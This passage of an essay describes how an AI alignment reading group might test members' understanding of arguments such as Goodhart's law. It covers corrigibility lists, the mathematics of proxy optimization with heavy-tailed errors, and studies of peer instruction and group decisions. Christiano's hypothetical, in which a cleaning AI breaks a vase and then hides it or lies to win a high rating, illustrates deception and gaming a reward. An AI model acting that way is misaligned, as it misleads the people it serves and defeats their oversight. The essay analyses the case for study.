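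Nobody had said in advance how to compare the lists either. Udell (2022) reposted Yudkowsky's list in *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*, and the researcher Thomas Kwa commented that most of the difference between it and two of the readers' attempts seemed to be taste. After talking to Yudkowsky, Kwa had a better sense of what had generated the list and thought it "pretty good and non-arbitrary", though still partly a matter of taste. A group that sets this kind of exercise should therefore ask members for the reasoning behind their lists and mark that.

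Christiano had predicted that the result would come down to taste, and didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of corrigible behaviors, so he offered an argument instead. Suppose an AI breaks a vase while cleaning someone's house. It could tell the owner, clean up and say nothing, hide the evidence badly, or buy an identical vase and lie so well that the owner never finds out. The owner would rate the first option highly and the next two progressively worse, but would also rate the last one highly because nothing would seem wrong. The highly rated behaviors therefore fall into two separate groups, with badly rated ones in between. Christiano thought this made the line between corrigible and incorrigible behavior less arbitrary than it looks. A marker who counted principles would have given this answer no credit, although it shows more understanding than many of the lists.

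### Deriving the mathematics of Goodhart's law

A mathematical derivation is much easier to mark. Suppose a score *U* is the sum of a true value *V* and an error *X*:

*U* = *V* + *X*.

The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0. What true value should we expect for something with a score of *u*?

If the true value and the error are equally spread out, they are interchangeable, so each must contribute half the score on average. A score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2.

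The general case takes a little more work. Write var(*V*) for the variance of *V*, which measures how spread out it is.

1. Let *k* = var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*)), and let *R* = *V* − *kU* be whatever is left of the true value after subtracting *k* times the score.
2. Since *U* = *V* + *X*, it follows that *R* = (1 − *k*)*V* − *kX*.
3. The covariance of *R* and *U*, which measures how far they vary together, is (1 − *k*)var(*V*) − *k* var(*X*), because *V* and *X* are independent. This equals var(*V*) − *k*(var(*V*) + var(*X*)), which is 0.
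4. *R* and *U* are both combinations of the same two independent normal variables. For such combinations, zero covariance means that they are independent.
5. So learning the score reveals nothing about *R*, and its average is still 0. Since *V* = *kU* + *R*, the expected true value at a score of *u* is *ku*, or

*u* · var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*)).

With equal variances, *k* is one half and a score of 4 again implies 2. If the error's variance is three times that of the true value, *k* is one quarter and the same score implies 1. If the score is the average of three ratings, each with an independent error that has the same variance as the true value, the error's variance falls to a third of the true value's, *k* rises to three quarters, and a score of 4 implies 3. A member who has only memorized "half" will get the last two wrong.

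A fluent member is likely to miss that the expected true value never falls as the score rises. At a score of 10 it is 5, so the company that had its model write 1,000 answers instead of 10 could expect to show its users better ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that the correlation between score and true value falls to zero as selection gets harsher, but very slowly. The top scores end up close together while the true values behind them still vary, so the score becomes a poor guide to which of the top-scoring answers is best.

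### When the error has a heavy tail

Step 4 of the derivation depends on normal distributions, in which extreme values are far rarer than in heavy-tailed ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023) concludes that this difference largely determines how hard one should optimize a flawed measure, as long as the measure's errors are independent of the true value.

Suppose the true value is still normal, with a variance of 1, but the error is now always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*³. The average true value of everything that reaches a given score is then roughly:

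| Score of at least | Normal error with variance 1 | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

The error alone exceeds 100 about once in a million cases, while the true value exceeds even 10 less than once in 10²³ cases. So nearly everything that scores 100 does so because of a huge error. Since errors are independent of true values, the true values of these high scorers average close to 0, as they would in a random sample.

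With the heavy-tailed error, a good true value barely helps. Something with a true value of 2 needs an error of 98 to score 100, which is just 6 percent more likely than the error of 100 it would need with a true value of 0. High scorers are therefore hardly better than anything else. With a normal error, a true value of 2 makes even a score of 10 about 80 million times more likely, because the error needed is 8 instead of 10, so harsh selection on the score strongly favors high true values.

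Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a broad class of distributions. They assume that the average true value is finite, that when two errors add up to something enormous, almost always only one of them is large, and that extreme true values become rare sufficiently faster than extreme errors. The expected true value of items scoring above a threshold then returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. To prove this, they write the expected value as a ratio of two integrals, split the range of true values into four regions and show that none of them can keep the ratio above the average. A group wouldn't need to ask its members for the full proof. The explanation about scoring 100 contains the main idea, and a member who can produce it alone has understood a good deal.

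Even someone who has heard of heavy tails can easily make two mistakes here. One is to put the variances into the earlier formula. The heavy-tailed error has a variance of only 0.75, so the formula would make it look less harmful than the normal error. The other is to forget that the result depends on how the tail of the errors compares with the tail of the true values. If both have exactly the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument still works, and a score of 100 implies an expected true value of 50.

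### Worthless or worse

Even in the heavy-tailed case, the expected true value falls only to the average, so optimizing the score neither helps nor harms. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "catastrophic" as in catastrophic forgetting, where an AI model that learns a new task loses its ability to do an old one but does not become much worse than chance at it. The assumption that errors are independent of true values rules out an infinitely bad outcome.

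Step 4 of the Goodhart argument is that people would find the outcome worthless or worse. Independent errors can make the outcome worthless, but not worse than that. A member who ends her derivation with "therefore a powerful optimizer will destroy what we value" has concluded more than her premises support, and a marker should look for the gap there.

Harm becomes possible when the error depends on the true value. In the hospital example, each nurse the AI system moves raises its score and lowers the quality of care, so the score overstates the quality of care most when patients are worst off. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the true value can't fall below 0, averages 1, and tends to have larger errors when it is low. Among cases with an error of exactly *x*, the average true value is 2/*x*, or 0.02 for an error of 100. Since the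 highest scores come from the largest errors, maximizing the score drives the true value toward 0, its lowest possible value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that the expected true value can also fall without limit, even if the error has the same average and variance at every true value.

People could call at least three different results "the mathematics of Goodhart's law". A group should say which one it wants, or better, leave out the independence assumption and see whether anyone asks for it.

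### What a successful derivation proves

A member who derives the result alone has shown that she can get from the premises to the conclusion, but not that the premises are true. For example, someone has to measure a real reward model's errors to find out whether they have heavy tails, or whether they depend on the quality of the answers the model scores.

Several successful derivations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose five members work in separate rooms and all conclude that a higher score always means a better expected result. They may all have assumed normal, independent errors because they learned from texts that use that assumption. Since each of them checked the steps, their agreement is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but poor evidence about the hospital. Their errors about the hospital are so correlated that five people provide little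 more evidence than one. The premises also come from a single source if the organizer wrote them for everyone.

People with the same education can also miss the same mistakes in the steps. People who all learned that rational agents maximize expected utility could each derive that claim while assuming, without noticing, that the agent can compare any two options. Two derivations by different routes are better evidence than two by the same route. For example, an error in the covariance would not affect the argument from symmetry, so getting 2 from both is a useful check.

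The group also cannot be sure that a member derived the argument rather than remembered it, and the member may not know either. One commenter on *Truly Part Of You* described working out the quadratic formula from scratch, but could not tell how much "faint memories" had guided the work. Changing the problem, by tripling the error's variance or making the two tails alike, helps to distinguish derivation from memory.

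### What a failure shows

Failing to derive an argument is weaker evidence of a gap than succeeding is of understanding. Another commenter on the same essay had taught themselves mathematics up to calculus, trying to understand every proof. Understanding the proofs reliably helped them solve problems, but they felt they could not have found most of the proofs alone. By Ylikoski's standard they understood a good deal, since they could apply what they had learned. Finding a proof takes ingenuity and often luck as well as understanding, and the people who first found these proofs had usually built on earlier work.

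Experts forget derivations too. A researcher who uses the formula every week may not have seen its proof since college, and looking it up is a sensible use of her time. Fisher and Keil's graduates overrated their grasp of things they had forgotten, and she differs from them only if she knows what she has forgotten. If she says that she couldn't prove the formula but that it requires normal, independent errors, she still knows when not to use it. She has kept more useful knowledge than a student who can write out all five steps but applies the result to the hospital.

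Deriving an argument successfully can be much stronger evidence of understanding than failing is of not understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of members who understand an argument could derive it in half an hour, and 10 percent of those who don't could write something that passes. If a member has an even chance of understanding it, success raises the odds that she does to 6 to 1. Failure lowers them only to 4 to 9, or about a 31 percent chance. With a harder derivation, which perhaps only 20 percent of those who understand could complete, failure would be almost no evidence that she doesn't understand.

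We learn more from where she stopped. If she can't begin, but carries on easily once she hears that the true value and the error are equally spread out, she was probably missing a mathematical trick. If she gets the same hint and still insists that the true value must collapse because the score has become a target, she has a gap in her understanding of Goodhart's law.

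## How could a group run these tests and read the results?

A group that combines explanations, predictions and derivations has to order them carefully, because one test can spoil the next. Once somebody has explained step 4 of the Goodhart argument aloud, the other members' explanations no longer show what they knew beforehand. The session below avoids this and should take about an hour and a half, or two hours with a derivation. Nobody has tried it on an alignment group, but researchers have tested several of its parts on students.

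1. The organizer picks one argument and hands out its exact wording, such as "A powerful AI system that maximizes a proxy for what people care about will bring about an outcome they find worthless or worse." Without a fixed wording, members may rate one argument and explain another.
2. Members read the four marking criteria. Each then notes privately whether they accept the argument, and predicts what mark out of 8 their explanation will get. The prediction and the mark are on the same scale, so the organizer can subtract one from the other.
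3. Members write alone, without notes or devices. Any derivation comes first, because a question about step 4 gives away the missing premise. Then they explain step 4 and answer a transfer question, with reasons.
4. Two people who did not take the test mark the answers, which carry numbers instead of names. A marker who knows that the senior member wrote an answer may fill in a step she left out. The markers keep the results to themselves for now.
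5. Members discuss the transfer question, and give their reasons before they say which answer they chose.
6. Everyone answers a fresh question of the same kind alone. Only then does the organizer return the marks and go through the answers. This can't be skipped, since the people who predicted a loan model's output stayed overconfident until they saw their results.

### Telling learning from copying

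The last two steps come from peer instruction, a teaching method in which students answer a multiple-choice question alone, discuss it with their neighbors and answer it again. More of them are usually right the second time, but some may have copied a neighbor who seemed to know the answer. *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions* (Smith et al., 2009) tested for this by having students then answer a new question alone, on the same concept but with a different story.

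They used 16 pairs of questions in a genetics course with 350 students. Bruff (2009) reports in a blog post that 52 percent of students were right on their own, 68 percent were right after discussion, and 73 percent were right on the new question. Students who switched from a wrong answer to the right one might have copied it. If they had learned only which button to press, they would have had to guess among four options on the new question and would have been right about 25 percent of the time. They were right 77 percent of the time. Scheffer's *A Summary and Commentary* adds that students who were wrong both times still got the new question right 44 percent of the time. Some groups also found the right answer although no member had started with it.

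On the hardest questions, the share of right answers rose from 16 percent to 32 and then 54. Part of that rise is probably an artifact, because Smith and colleagues called a pair of questions hard when few students got the first one right, which tends to select pairs whose first question happened to be harder than the second. Bruff also points out that nobody compared these students with others who spent the same time thinking alone, and that the gains might not last until an exam weeks later. A discussion group can check whether its gains last by asking another question of the same kind after a few months.

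Porter, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Instruction*, repeated the experiment in two computing courses, with 51 and 45 students. A coin toss decided which question in each pair came first. Students voted in silence and did not see the right answer or the class's votes before answering the new question.

| Course | Right on the new question, among students who switched from wrong to right | Right on the new question, among students who were right both times |
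|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 77% | 90% |
| Computer architecture | 68% | 76% |
| Theory of computation | 53% | 62% |

On the fresh question, computing students who had switched to the right answer did worse than genetics students who had switched. Computing students who had been right all along also did worse than their genetics counterparts, probably because the paired questions in computing were less alike. Porter and colleagues therefore divide the percentage of switchers who got the fresh question right by the percentage for students who had been right all along, which gives between 85 and 89 percent in every course. A group whose members do badly on the fresh question should make the same comparison before concluding that they copied.

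Paired questions can also be too alike. One pair asked how long a program would take on four processor cores and then on two, and supplied the formula. 93 percent of students were right on the first question after discussion and the same share on the second, but a student could answer the second by putting a different number into the formula.

For Goodhart's law, the group could discuss the telephone company, where a more accurate count of complaints doesn't help. The fresh question might be about a delivery company that hires the ten drivers with the best customer ratings in a trial week. The drivers don't know how the company chooses, and they turn out to be good, but not as good as their ratings suggested. Members are asked whether a four-week trial would help. It would, because one week's ratings contain a lot of luck. A member who took only "better measurement doesn't help" from the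 discussion will get this wrong.

Here too, members should give a reason with each answer. To discourage guessing, the physics classes described in *Enhanced conceptual understanding through formative assessment* require students to name the concept behind their answer. That requirement would work badly in a discussion group, because naming the concept is what fluent members do best.

### Why members write before they talk

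Members who simply start talking may leave out what only one of them knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read everything, 83 percent of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though the four members together had all eight. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A.

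Discussion did not correct members' view of the candidates. In one version, 61 percent of members favored candidate B beforehand and 75 percent did afterward. Seven of the groups with divided information chose A, and all seven included at least two people who had favored A from the start.

Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of such tasks in 2012. Their main result was that groups decided better when they pooled more of what only one member knew (a correlation of .56), as reported in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). They also found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). A financial incentive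 to choose well doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with one still picked the inferior option most of the time.

Only one member of an alignment group may have noticed that the short form of the Goodhart argument omits a premise. If the members write down their points before anyone speaks, the organizer can read out the ones that appear on just one or two sheets, without naming the writers.

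A drawback of writing first is that people who have settled on an answer alone tend to favor information that supports it. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that, for this reason, almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if they shared everything they knew.

Hearing other people's verdicts first also makes group decisions worse. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. Of these people, 28 percent solved the hidden profile, compared with 61 percent of those who did not know the preferences. In face-to-face groups, 40 percent succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 percent when they began with preferences.

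Teachers can easily mistake the influence of a visible majority for learning. In *Does Displaying the Class Results Affect Student Discussion during Peer Instruction?*, 629 biology students answered questions before and after discussion, and some saw a graph of the class's first answers in between. Students who had first chosen a less common answer switched to the most common one 49 percent of the time if they saw the graph and 33 percent of the time if they didn't. The most common answer was nearly always correct, so the extra switching looked like progress. An organizer who announces that seven of the eight members accept the argument can expect a similar shift toward the majority view.

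In these experiments, a participant could pass on a candidate's good point in one sentence, whereas a reading group member who understands step 4 may need several minutes and some questions to get it across. The researchers also arranged the information so that what everyone knew was misleading, while what everyone in a reading group knows may well be right. Some groups in the experiments also succeeded. In Sharika and colleagues' version, 23 of 44 groups chose the best candidate for a university job after hearing that only one was the most suitable. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less when they believe a task has a demonstrably correct answer. "What is missing between step 3 and the conclusion?" has such an answer, unlike "What do we make of the Goodhart argument?"

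### An invented group of eight

Suppose eight members take the test and get the following results, which are invented.

| Member | Predicted mark | Mark | Gap | Accepts the argument | Transfer question | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 4 | yes | wrong | no |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 | yes | wrong | no |
| C | 7 | 6 | 1 | yes | wrong | no |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 | yes | right | no |
| E | 6 | 2 | 4 | yes | wrong | no |
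| F | 8 | 4 | 4 | yes | right | no |
| G | 4 | 5 | −1 | no | right | yes |
| H | 5 | 3 | 2 | yes | wrong | no |
| Group | average 6.0 | average 3.5 | average 2.5 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The group's calibration gap is therefore

6.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 points out of 8.

Seven of the eight members accept the argument, but only three could apply it to a new case. That is about 38 percent of this group, but eight people are too few to give a precise estimate for alignment groups in general. If these eight were a random sample of people in such groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who can apply the argument would run from roughly 9 to 76 percent. If the true share were 9 percent, three or more right answers out of eight would be rare, and if it were 76 percent, three or fewer would be equally rare.

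If the organizer cares only about these eight people, the count is exact for this question, but another question might have suited different members.

The gap is better established, because seven of the eight members overrated themselves, most of them by a lot. Its 95 percent interval is about 1 to 4 points. But that calculation treats the marks as correct, and a marker who is two points too strict would produce most of the gap alone. This is a good reason to have two markers and to recheck the answers if their marks differ much.

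Now suppose that six members answer the fresh question correctly after the discussion. Four members have improved and one has got worse. This is weak evidence that the discussion helped. If it had no effect and the questions were equally hard, five changes would still split four to one or five to zero, in either direction, three times in eight.

### When the results disagree

Member C explained step 4 well but got the transfer question wrong. She may have memorized a good explanation, or she may understand the mechanism and have misread the question. Her written reasons will often show which. If they don't, the organizer can change one detail of her own example and ask her what would happen.

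Member D had the opposite result: he predicted correctly but explained the idea poorly. He might have guessed, but the markers counted an answer as right only if the reason was right too, so he more likely understands the idea and writes about it badly. A short conversation would test his understanding better than another page of writing.

Only G managed the derivation, and the group can infer little about the others from that. But G is also the only member who rejects the argument, and she expected a lower mark than she got. In an open discussion she would have faced seven people who were surer of themselves, and might have kept quiet. The group should find out which premise she doubts before it counts the seven who agree, although her results don't show that the argument is wrong.

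If nearly everyone gets a question wrong for similar and sensible reasons, the organizer should suspect the question. Members may have made an assumption that the organizer forgot to exclude, or the model answer may be mistaken.

### What it costs

Much of the work is writing the paired questions before the meeting. The instructors in Porter and colleagues' experiment found this difficult. They usually wrote several drafts and had a colleague check that the two questions were equally hard, and they noticed that they tended to write the easier one first. A chatbot can draft questions quickly, but somebody should still work through both before the group sees them.

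Embarrassment may be a larger obstacle than time. Nicholson and colleagues took their title from a group member who admitted to having "just been pretending". Members will find it easier to leave a blank or write "I don't know why" if their own marks are private and the group sees only averages. In a group of eight, people recognize one another's handwriting and favorite phrases, so the organizer should type up anything the group will discuss. It would also help if the senior member took the test.

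High stakes can damage the discussion too. *Instructional Interactions*, an ASCB guide for biology teachers, compares a course in which right answers counted heavily toward the grade with one in which they didn't. Partners gave different answers less than 10 percent of the time in the high-stakes course and about 35 percent of the time in the other. Students seem to look for whoever knows the answer when their grade depends on it. The same could happen in a group that used its marks to decide who leads a project.

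A strict time limit favors quick writers, so the organizer should allow enough time for almost everyone to finish and offer to write down spoken answers.

If a group repeats these tests, members may start preparing for the test itself. After three sessions, they will know that a full-mark answer includes a case where the explanation fails, and some will memorize one for every argument on the syllabus. Their marks will then rise faster than their understanding, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The best protection is for the organizer to write new questions for each session and use each one only once.

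A chatbot can write an answer that earns full marks, and a member who hands it in may even feel she understands it. A group that meets in person can prevent this by putting phones away. An online group can't check whether members use a chatbot, so it could replace the written explanation with a short call in which the organizer changes a detail and asks what follows. Members also have less reason to cheat if nothing depends on the mark.

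### How much checking is enough

For most meetings, an informal, unmarked version is enough. Before the discussion, members can spend five minutes writing two or three sentences in answer to one transfer question, then read their reasons aloud. If the answers differ, the group has found something worth discussing that it would otherwise have missed. If the answers agree and the reasons are good, the group can move on.

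The full two-hour session is worthwhile when people outside the group will rely on its agreement, or when several members will have to apply the argument separately. Examples include a team about to spend a year on a project because of the Goodhart argument, the instructors of a course, and the signatories of advice to a government. Such groups should ask several transfer questions instead of one, and they also need evidence that the premises are true.

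When a decision depends on whether one person understands the concept, such as the engineer who will choose the reward for a training run, the group would learn more by asking her five questions than by asking each member one.
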